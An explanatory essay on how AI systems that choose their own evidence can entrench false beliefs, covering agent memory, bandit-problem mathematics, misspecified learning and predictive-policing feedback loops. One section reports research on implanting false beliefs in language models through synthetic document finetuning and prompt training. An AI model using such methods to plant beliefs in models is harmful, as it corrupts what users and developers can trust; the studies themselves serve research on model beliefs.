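# AI systems that choose their own evidence, and how false beliefs become entrenched

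## What it means for an AI system to choose its own evidence

Many AI systems now choose part of the material they learn from. A research agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) decides which pages to open. An assistant with a memory decides what to record about its work, and a developer may let one model write or filter the text that the next one trains on. Choosing is often useful, but it can leave a false belief uncorrected. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's software finds one morning that the nightly download from a supplier has failed. It writes in its notes file that the supplier has dropped the old file format, when in fact a password has expired. The next day the agent treats the note as fact, searches for guides to converting the old format into a new one, and opens four of them. All four are accurate, but none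 mentions a password, so the agent doesn't correct its note.

This is a selection loop, a cycle in which a system's current beliefs determine what it observes or keeps, and that material then shapes its later beliefs. Nobody deceived the agent, and such a loop can be harmless, as when a doctor orders tests based on a hypothesis. The problem in the example is that guides to file conversion would read the same whether the note was true or false, so reading them could not have corrected it. Trying to log in by hand would have revealed the answer within seconds. That attempt would have been an outside check, a signal that does not come from the system's own judgement. Test results, measurements and human labels are also outside checks.

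Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward* that a system that generates its own training data has no criterion of its own for telling good data from bad. They offer this as a premise and do not test it. Their experiment is a small proof of concept for one remedy, in which a model trained only on actions that had really freed disk space.

### Weights and context

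How long a false belief lasts depends a good deal on whether the loop runs through a language model's weights or its context. The weights are a very long list of numbers that the model uses to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. In training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the text that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. In later stages, the algorithm may instead reward whole answers and make the rewarded ones more likely. The developer normally freezes the weights after training, so when somebody uses the model, only its context changes. The context is the text the model has in front of it, including the question, the earlier conversation, any pages it has opened and any notes that the surrounding software has loaded. A model can pick up a new fact from its context and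 use it well, but it loses the fact when that context is gone.

If a model writes, scores or filters training text for itself or a successor, its mistakes can end up in the weights, where they may affect every later conversation and cannot be removed by deleting a line. Agent memory is text that an agent writes during its work and reads back later, with the weights unchanged. A mistake there lasts as long as the file does, but someone who knows which sentence is wrong can delete it. A collection of documents from which the agent retrieves passages behaves in much the same way. Live browsing and live experiments form the shortest loop. The agent's current guess determines its next query, the result enters the context, and the process may end within an hour. But the agent may write its conclusion into its notes, and a developer may later train on them, so an error can move from the context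 to a file and then into the weights. At each stage the system can choose what to observe before it knows the result, or what to keep after it has seen the result.

By the autumn of 2026 the large laboratories were selling or previewing products built around such choices. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming" as a research preview. A scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns, and curates the memories that the agent will use later. Users decide how often this happens and also, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, whether the agent may update its memory automatically. In the programme of its developer conference, Anthropic (2026) describes the result as "self-learning systems" and says that dreaming both verifies and enriches memories. The verification is an outside check only if it uses something beyond the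 agent's own records. OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming", for the memory architecture that it presented for ChatGPT in June, which synthesises information over longer periods, according to Exame's *A nova fronteira da IA não é responder perguntas* (2026). On September 29 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents with their own cloud computer and browser that retain context and keep working after the user has left. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compares them with Meta's Muse, which works in a similar way, and relies on the companies' own descriptions of both. The figures on memory need some care, because the 39% gain that Rijo reports in *Agent memory* (2026) comes from Anthropic's internal evaluation of its own agents, and Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026) reports its study second-hand. In that study, once facts had changed, an agent that only ever added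 to its memory scored 0.21 and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The experiments on belief described below, several of whose researchers work at Anthropic, all depend on models that write training data.

### What counts as a false belief

An AI system believes a claim if, consistently across contexts, it answers and acts as though the claim is true. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, likewise use "belief" as shorthand for what they can measure. One false sentence is poor evidence of a false belief, because a model playing Aristotle will assert that the Earth stands still and a minute later, out of character, give the modern answer.

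Researchers can get better evidence by deliberately planting a falsehood in a model and testing how firmly the model believes it, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant 24 false claims of varying plausibility, from invented recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One method was a system prompt (text placed at the start of the conversation) that argued for the claim. Another was a targeted edit to the model's weights. The third, synthetic document finetuning, continued the model's training on a mix of 40,000 synthetic documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. A language model had written the synthetic documents, which included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, as though the claim were true.

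They then applied three tests of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it? One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The researchers asked for smart-oven code, for safety rules in a commercial kitchen, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.
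- **Robustness under challenge.** Does the claim survive when the model reads that someone has trained it on a falsehood, when it must find the errors in a text that asserts the claim, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation.** Here the instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and has learned on everyday statements to separate true from false. On which side does the implanted claim fall?

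The prompted models did well on generality, using the false claim in code and estimates much as the models with extra training did. Someone who looked only at this work could easily have concluded that the prompted models believed the claim. When challenged, however, they often gave it up, while the trained models mostly held on to it unless it flatly contradicted basic science or history. The surgical edits did badly throughout.

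The probe results were less clear. A standard probe classed most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, trained on other implanted facts, classed most of them as false. But among the most plausible claims from training, it missed all the invented events dated after the end of the model's original training data, and three in five of those dated before. Slocum and colleagues warn that this probe may be detecting traces of the artificial documents, which need not mean the model disbelieves the claims, so the internal test is probably the least reliable. The tests also don't always agree on a single claim. The model with the implanted inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems but then correctly marked it as false in a text it had to criticise, so by the definition above it believed the law at most partly.

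Training does not always produce beliefs, and context sometimes does. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The model took on the characters almost perfectly. But on a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, claims that the persona would have held but that are false today moved only 0.05, and the model defended them against a challenge only 14% of the time. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after narrow finetuning. In that case, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The effect evidently depends on what the training text teaches the model to do. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that training on chats that told the model to pretend a claim was true did not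 implant the claim. When they instead trained on documents that each began with a disclaimer saying the contents were false, the disclaimer reduced belief only in the most absurd claims. The models absorbed the contents even though they could identify the documents as false when asked. This is relevant wherever a model's own output goes back into its training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to change how it treats facts in its prompt. Without this training, the model often goes along with a false fact in its prompt but almost always names the prompt as the source. The researchers trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a marked slot of the prompt, and then tested it by filling the slot with facts that had not appeared in training. They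 counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention where it came from. On simple questions, that rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after ten thousand. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public collections. The model also abandoned these beliefs under push-back more easily than a belief given its own training run. A further stage of training, which penalised any mention of the prompt, raised the rate again, but the researchers say this result is harder to trust because they were training on the same measure they used to evaluate the model.

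Training therefore partly determines whether a model keeps track of where a claim came from. The experiment did not involve agents' notes, but it suggests that a model can doubt a line more easily when it treats the line as "what my notes state" than when it treats it as its own knowledge.

More reasoning does very little to dislodge a deeply held false belief. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to be critical and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, but it changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Pointing out contradictions with other known facts did not make the models abandon the claim either, and they tended to find some vague way to reconcile the two. Evidence in the context worked much better. When the true account appeared as a web search result, belief in the implanted falsehood fell substantially. But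 a false account in the same format pulled unaltered models away from the truth about as strongly. Whether an agent that picks its own pages gives up a false belief therefore depends mostly on which pages it opens, though an accurate page may well correct the belief if the agent reads it.

### Confidence, and being wrong in different ways

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods of measuring it into three families: reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs, and having the model state a number. These methods can give different results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of three to nine billion parameters (weights), when just asked for a percentage,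 report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Such a model's stated confidence can hardly rise, so an experimenter testing whether a loop has made the model more confident has to count repeated answers or read the probabilities. Counting repeated answers can also mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer relies on this same measure.

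Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a system holds at 80%, 80% should be right. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ answers the average overconfidence is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-a_i).$$

A system can supply every $c_i$ by itself, but *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for self-consistency, points out that the $a_i$ require some external source of truth. A system that consults only its own judgement therefore cannot discover that it is overconfident. The same paper cites findings that current models are often overconfident and that training by reward can make this worse.

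These measures separate three outcomes that discussions of the subject often conflate: ordinary error, entrenchment, and growing confidence in a false belief. In the failed download example, the agent's note on the first day is an ordinary error, and if the agent tries the password on the second day and corrects the file, the error ends there. The belief is entrenched if it persists although evidence against it exists and the agent could obtain it, as when the login page is there all month and the agent never tries it. This can happen without any rise in confidence. If the agent is asked about the cause twenty times and blames the file format in twelve answers, and a month later the count is still twelve, the error has persisted with confidence unchanged at 60%. If the count has risen to nineteen and the password is still the real cause, the agent has also become more confident while wrong,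 and its user has less reason to suspect a mistake.

A single accuracy score is enough to reveal an error. To show entrenchment, researchers must follow the system over time and show that it could have obtained the contrary evidence. To show growing confidence in wrong answers, they must measure the system's confidence at least twice on answers that an outside source has marked as wrong.

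## A learner that stops testing the option it thinks is worse

The simplest selection loop has an agent choosing between two options, one it knows well and one it knows little about. The agent learns about an option only by choosing it. Statisticians call this problem a two-armed bandit, after an old nickname for slot machines, and it is small enough to solve on paper. Even if the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and sees only genuine results, it can go on believing forever that the better option is the worse one.

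### When evidence is free

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that seems to rule this out. He showed that an agent that reasons coherently never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them.) *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces the proof and its forerunners, including a note Frank Ramsey never published and a closely related argument the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made in 1931.

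Suppose the agent must pick one of several acts. Act $j$ has utility $u_{ij}$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and the agent gives that hypothesis the probability $P(H_i)$. Before it picks, it may make an observation with possible outcomes $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on. Good's theorem comes down to this inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\;\;\ge\;\;\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

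The right-hand side is the value of choosing one act in advance, and the left-hand side is the value of waiting for the outcome and then picking the best act for it. An agent that waits can always pick the same act whatever the outcome, so it cannot expect to do worse. In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare such an agent to a government that may set a separate tax regime for each state and so does at least as well as with one regime for the whole country. The gain is zero when no outcome would change the agent's choice.

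"Free" means that the observation takes no money or time and involves no missed opportunity. The observation must not influence the events that determine whether the act succeeds. The agent must also update by conditionalization, so that its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has observed. The theorem is only about expected value, so a free observation can still mislead the agent in a particular case.

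Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for free evidence if the agent cannot tell exactly what it has observed. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance locates the hand only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even. If it points at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd. The agent can bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, the agent should refuse both bets. After looking, it gives the wrong answer a probability of two thirds and buys the losing bet. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which someone can have evidence without knowing that they have it. The difficulty doesn't arise in a bandit problem, because each try ends in a clear success or failure.

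Good also applied his theorem to evidence the agent already holds. Reading a record counts as an observation, so an agent should read all its records if doing so takes almost no resources.

### When every try has a price

In a bandit problem evidence is not free, because an agent that tries the doubtful option gives up a turn with the other one. Suppose the known option pays a dollar half the time. The unknown option truly pays a dollar 60% of the time, but the agent starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures its estimate of the rate is

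$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

which is at least one half exactly when $s\ge f$. The agent tries the unknown option as long as the estimate is at least one half. It therefore quits the first time failures outnumber successes. From then on it takes the known option, learns nothing more about the other, and never has a reason to go back.

How likely is that? Let $h$ be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of successes. With probability 0.4 the first try fails and it has already happened. With probability 0.6 the first try succeeds, and failures must then make up one step to draw level and another to get ahead. Each of those steps has probability $h$ again, so

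$$h = 0.4 + 0.6\,h^2 .$$

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because an option that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of staying ahead for ever. This is the ratio of the failure rate to the success rate, 0.4/0.6. So two agents in three end up permanently with the worse option and lose ten cents a round on average. Most of them abandon the better option early: 40% of all agents do so after a single try, and 54% have done so by the fifth.

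The agent's confidence is modest. If it quits after one failure, it still gives the abandoned option a 25% chance of being the better one. If it quits after one success and two failures, that chance is 31%, and it approaches 50% for agents that quit after a long run. The false belief is therefore entrenched even though the agent's confidence in it never exceeds 75% and stops changing once the agent quits. A calibration test would not reveal the problem. Given many unknown options whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, agents that quit after one failure would be wrong a quarter of the time, as their stated confidence implies.

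Good's theorem holds throughout this example. After that first failure, the agent should accept the true rate if someone offered it for free, since knowing it would be worth about four cents a round on average. But the agent can only learn more by trying again, which costs about 17 cents in expected payoff, and a single success would only bring its estimate back to one half. The agent stays wrong because it decides whether to try again, even though each try would be an outside check on its estimate.

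An agent that overestimates the unknown option keeps trying it and so gets the evidence that corrects the mistake. Suppose the option pays only 40% of the time but succeeds on the first try. The agent's estimate rises to two thirds, so it tries again, and further tries bring the estimate down. It is certain to quit eventually, after ten further tries on average. An underestimate, however, persists because the agent stops trying the option. Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. The effect lowers the average estimate across a population of learners. If a thousand agents face the option that pays 60%, a third of them keep trying it and come to estimate its rate correctly, while the rest quit and keep their low estimates. The average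 estimate across all thousand settles at about 45%.

### Patience helps, up to a point

So far, the agent has considered only the current round. One that also cares about later rounds has a reason to accept a few losses, because what it learns may improve its choices for a long time, but it can still settle on the wrong option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who can charge one of a few prices and does not know how demand responds to them. Even a seller who follows the best possible long-run policy may never learn the true demand, and may settle on the wrong price. Economists now treat this as a general fact. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, write that when options are independent and an agent discounts future rewards, there is always some chance that it "optimally settles for an objectively suboptimal arm".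 *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) cites a related result by Banks and Sundaram from 1992 that every time the optimal strategy turns to an option, there is a positive probability that it will stay with that option for ever.

Suppose the agent in the two-option example values each round's reward at 95% of the previous round's. After one failure, it should keep testing the option that failed. The next try costs it 17 cents in expectation, but there is a one-in-six chance that the next two tries both succeed. That would raise the estimate to 60% and add an expected ten cents to every later round. Discounted and multiplied by one sixth, this gain is worth about 30 cents.

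After three failures in a row, the agent's estimate has fallen to 20%, so another try costs 30 cents. Even if that try revealed the true rate exactly, the expected gain over all later rounds would be only about 12 cents. The agent therefore quits, which is the right choice given what it knows. But an option that pays 60% of the time begins with three failures in 6.4% of cases, so the chance that this agent permanently gives up on such an option is at least that high. A more patient agent would keep trying for longer, but at any fixed discount rate, enough failures in a row would make it quit too.

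Sharing information doesn't remove the problem if no agent is willing to gather it. In social bandit problems, many agents each make a choice and can see earlier agents' results. An agent that makes only one choice gains nothing from exploring, since the benefit goes to those who come later. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes how such a group can converge on a worse option and stop exploring, and notes that theorists have proved this happens with positive probability in a wide range of learning problems.

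### Paying the agent to explore

The standard remedy is an exploration bonus, which raises an option's score above its estimated value while the agent is still unsure about it. The optimal policy does this in bandit problems where rewards are discounted at a constant rate, a case Gittins and Wang (1992) study in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*. The policy scores every option and chooses the one with the highest score, which is the expected immediate reward plus an adjustment for uncertainty and for the chance of resolving it by choosing the option. But the agent's discount rate limits the size of that adjustment, so the small risk of permanent error remains.

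A cruder way to get a bonus is to start the agent off as an optimist. In place of the uniform prior, give it a prior that statisticians write as Beta(5,1), which amounts to pretending that it has already seen four successes. Its first estimate is then 83%, and it quits only when failures outnumber successes by five. Each of those five steps has probability 2/3, so the chance of abandoning the better option falls from 67% to

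$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\approx 13\%.$$

Simply forcing the agent to make ten tries before it may quit does much less, and leaves the figure at about 41%.

When the unknown option really is worse, an agent with the uniform prior loses an average of 50 cents before it quits, and the optimistic agent loses $2.50. These amounts do not depend on how bad the option is, because a worse option costs more per try but the agent quits sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly. Whether optimism is worth the extra $2 depends on how many rounds are left. If the unknown option pays out 60% of the time, optimism cuts the expected loss from quitting too early from roughly $67 to $13 over a thousand rounds. With only twenty rounds left, the better option could earn at most $2 more in expectation, so the optimism is hard to justify.

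To rule out permanent error altogether, the bonus must grow while the agent ignores an option. The well-known upper confidence bound rule does this by adding

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

to the average payoff so far, where $t$ is the number of rounds played and $n$ the number of times the agent has tried the option. If the agent neglects the option, $n$ stands still while $t$ rises, and sooner or later the total passes one half and the agent tries again. The guarantee is expensive. Against an option that truly pays 40%, this rule makes about 1,840 tries in the first 10,000 rounds and gives up about $184. The cost then grows slowly, to about $276 after a million rounds, but it never stops growing. Practitioners often use a smaller bonus for this reason. And all these sums assume that a bad try costs the agent a dollar at most, which is not true of an agent that might delete a database to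 find out what happens.

### When the truth is not among the possibilities

In the cases above, the agent always assigned some probability to the truth. A uniform prior includes a rate of 60%, and enough tries would have led the agent to it. Economists call a model misspecified if none of the possibilities the agent considers is true. With such a model, more evidence can make the agent more confident in something false.

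*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a seller of this kind. In a version with made-up numbers, the seller considers two models of demand. Both assume that each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by 20 a day, when the true figure is 10. They differ only in how large overall demand is. The best price would be $3.50 under the high-demand model and $2.50 under the low-demand model.

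| Price | True average sales | High-demand model predicts | Low-demand model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| $2.50 | 65 | 90 | 50 |

At $3.50, true sales of 55 a day are closer to the high-demand model's prediction of 70 than to the low-demand model's 30, so they support the high-demand model, which recommends that price. At $2.50, true sales of 65 are closer to the low-demand model's 50 than to the high-demand model's 90, so they support the low-demand model. Whichever price the seller charges, the evidence supports the model that recommends it. But the lower price brings in $162.50 a day and the higher one $192.50.

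The seller becomes almost certain of the low-demand model because it collects evidence every day. The agent in the earlier example stayed at 75% because it stopped collecting evidence when it gave up on the unknown option. If the seller's daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20, a typical day at $2.50 multiplies the odds in favour of the low-demand model by about 1.65, and a hundred days at that price will usually take the odds past a billion to one. If someone then persuaded the seller to try the higher price, it would need about as many days there to undo what it had learned.

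The seller can still settle on the worse price even if its method includes exploration. Dai and colleagues assume that it uses Thompson sampling, a common method in which the agent picks a model at random each day, according to the probability it currently gives each one, and acts as if that model were true. The seller therefore tries both prices as long as it is in doubt. They prove that its beliefs still end up concentrated on one model, and that luck in the early days helps decide which. With the numbers above, a seller that starts by giving the models equal probability has a one-half chance of ending at the worse price.

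The seller's own sales records contain evidence that the low-demand model is wrong. The model predicts 50 sales a day at $2.50, but after a hundred days the average will be close to 65, a gap far too large for chance to explain. But the seller uses Bayes' rule only to compare the two models with each other, so the low-demand model's poor fit doesn't lower the seller's confidence in it as long as the other model fits worse. Comparing predicted sales with actual sales would expose the error without reducing revenue.

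In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) gave the general definition of such a resting point. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief puts all its weight on the models closest to the truth, judged by the data that action produces. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both of the seller's prices meet these conditions. Their main theorem is that if the behaviour of agents who learn in this way settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also point out that a misspecified agent's beliefs can remain wrong, and can depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

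Another of their examples involves a teacher who praises good performances and criticises poor ones. Suppose the pupil's results vary from day to day purely by chance. The pupil will then tend to do better after an unusually poor result and worse after an unusually good one. A teacher who doesn't allow for this regression to the mean will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm, and each further term of teaching will seem to confirm it.

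A wrong model doesn't always lead to a fixed belief. If the seller underestimates how strongly customers react to the price, the evidence can favor whichever model it isn't using. For example, if sales actually fall by 30 per extra dollar, from 75 at $2.50 to 45 at $3.50, the low-demand model predicts sales better at the high price and the high-demand model predicts them better at the low price. Dai and colleagues show that the seller then switches between the two models forever. When an agent considers many models, they expect cycling to be rarer and beliefs usually to narrow to one or a few models, at least if the models' errors are roughly symmetrical.

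In 2017, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack worked out when an agent choosing between two possible models settles down. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, describe that account as complete for the two-model case. Dai and colleagues report that in the 2017 work, a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge but a patient agent's may never do so, even though patience reduces the risk of error when the truth is among the possibilities. Esponda and colleagues extended the analysis to many models by tracking how often the agent has taken each action. They found that in some cases where the agent keeps changing its mind, the share of time it spends on each action still settles down.

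### Language models at the same task

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models the bandit problem as a text game. Each round, the prompt described the options and reported the payoffs of earlier choices, and the model chose again. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many versions of the prompt. The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with instructions to reason step by step and a summary of past results computed by ordinary software. The most common failure was the one derived above, in which the model stopped choosing the best option early on and never returned to it. Some combinations failed in the opposite way and kept choosing almost evenly among the options, without using the results they had seen.

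Those models are now several generations old, but work from 2025 found similar behaviour. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested Google's small open Gemma 2 models, which tended to commit early to the best of the few options they had tried. The models could often explain correctly how to work out the best choice, but still picked the option that had done best so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more. A model that can describe the value of exploring but doesn't explore may not be confident that the neglected option is worse, and its choices alone can't show whether it is.

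Harris and Slivkins, in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), tested separately how well models use past data and how well they explore new options. When the models had to pick the best option from past data, they often struggled, and even with help they did worse than a simple linear regression. They were more useful for suggesting what to try among a very large number of meaningful options, such as web pages or search queries. An agent that can make such suggestions might overcome a bad first impression by thinking of something new to try, which the learner with two unlabelled options cannot do. These experiments all predate the models of 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the agents now on sale. The arithmetic of the two-option case still applies to any system that drops an option after a bad start and gets no more information about it.

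## Patrols sent where crime was recorded

The learner with two options goes wrong because it stops looking, but software that directs police patrols can go wrong even while it gathers new data every day. This can happen if it counts the crimes that officers find and ignores how often they went to look. American police departments began trying such software around 2010, under the name "predictive policing". Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of the police representatives who replied said their departments already used it, and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years.

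The best-known program was PredPol, from a Californian company of the same name. Its algorithm came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It divides a city into small squares and gives square $r$ on day $t$ a predicted crime rate of

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the square's background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of crimes already on record there, $\theta$ is the size of the "aftershock" that each one adds, and $\omega$ is the speed at which it fades. Officers go to the squares with the highest predicted rates. For earthquakes this works well because, in a remark that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes, "you have seismographs everywhere". Patrols are not everywhere, and some crimes enter the record mostly where an officer happens to be.

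### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what the algorithm would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey from 2011. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. But in the 2010 police record, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

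They then ran the PredPol algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it mostly flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was roughly equal in both groups according to the survey. The simulated patrols added nothing to the record, so there was no feedback loop yet, and the forecasts only reproduced a bias already in the data.

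In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed the extra records into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted squares grew well beyond its level in the first simulation. They describe the algorithm as becoming "increasingly confident", but they measured a ratio of predicted crime rates, which is the size of the error, not the probability that the forecast is right. The 20% increase was an assumption. Nobody had measured it in Oakland, where the police had turned down the software.

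### An urn with two colours

To find out why the loop runs away, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced it to an old device of probability theory, the Pólya urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the balls stand for the crimes on record. Each day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and note its colour.
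2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. If not, add nothing.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, and they simplify the task by assuming that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate.

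Suppose first that both areas have the same rate. If A holds two thirds of the balls, it gets two thirds of the visits and, on average, two thirds of the new finds. The new records match the existing belief whatever it is, so nothing pulls A's share back towards one half. In the long run, the share settles at a random value. If the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, A's final share follows the distribution Beta($n_A$, $n_B$). With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols is one in five. Even with ten balls of each colour, the chance that one area ends up with more than 60% is about 37%.

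Now let the rates differ slightly, with a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B. A fair allocation would give B 52.4% of the patrols. But the odds that the next find comes from B are

$$\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}\times\frac{n_B}{n_A}=1.1\times\frac{n_B}{n_A},$$

which is always 10% higher than the odds already in the urn. At equal shares, B supplies 52.4% of the finds. Once B holds 52.4% of the balls it supplies 54.8% of the finds, and so on upwards. Only a share of 1 stops the climb, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn reaches it in the limit with probability 1.

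The approach to this limit is slow, however. On the average path from ten balls of each colour, B reaches 60% of the patrols after about 37 years of daily visits and two thirds after nearly 800 years. For the first few decades, luck in the early finds matters more than the true difference between the areas, and the area that gets more patrols may well be the one with less crime.

The urn drifts faster when crime rates differ more between areas, and when old records are discarded, because a large stock of them slows any change. PredPol trains only on a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round, and simulated 1,000 days with the Oakland figures. The two areas with the most past incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrolling in proportion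 to crime would have sent 56.7% of the force to the first area, but the urn drifted towards sending all of it there. In this version, unlike the basic urn, an area can lose its last ball, and the officer then never visits it again.

### Weighting each find

Their correction is based on the fact that if two areas have equal crime rates, the one that gets nine visits in ten will also yield nine finds in ten. So when the officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball differs in colour from the first. If $s$ is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes $s\lambda_A(1-s)$, and the chance of adding a black one becomes $(1-s)\lambda_B s$. Both contain the factor $s(1-s)$, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ wherever the patrols go.

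If the rate is 10% in both areas, then over a thousand days the officer might visit A 900 times and find 90 crimes, and visit B 100 times and find 10. The rule discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B, which leaves nine from each.

Throwing data away is wasteful, and the same correction works by weighting. Each find counts as one divided by the probability of the visit that produced it:

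$$\frac{90}{0.9}=100\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10}{0.1}=100.$$

Survey statisticians have used this method since Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952, for samples in which some people are more likely to be picked than others. Ensign and colleagues note that their rule is a version of it that drops records at random instead of weighting them. They also applied it to PredPol by filtering the incoming records, leaving the program itself unchanged. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's allocations without the filter fluctuated wildly from run to run and missed the true ratio. With the filter, they fluctuated around that ratio, though still with considerable noise.

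The method works only if every area has some known chance of a visit, because no weight can make up for finds that never had a chance to occur. Ensign and colleagues chose where to send their simulated officer at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. A department that always patrols the twenty highest-ranked squares gives the others no chance of a visit. Even with random selection, a find in an area that gets one visit in a thousand is weighted so heavily that it can greatly change the estimate.

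### Crimes that the public reports

The main objection is that police forecasts rely largely on crimes reported by victims, which do not depend on where officers are. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had helped to develop the PredPol algorithm, make this point in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They write that a loop could still form with reported crime, but it would lead the police towards places where citizens call for help. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and police on the scene report about 6%.

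The urn can take in reports as well. Let finds by patrols have weight $w_d$ and reports by residents weight $w_r$, with $w_d+w_r=1$, and suppose that residents report crime at its true rate. The first area's share $x$ of the patrols then settles where it equals its share of the new records:

$$x=\frac{\lambda_1(w_r+w_d\,x)}{\lambda_1(w_r+w_d\,x)+\lambda_2\,(w_r+w_d(1-x))}.$$

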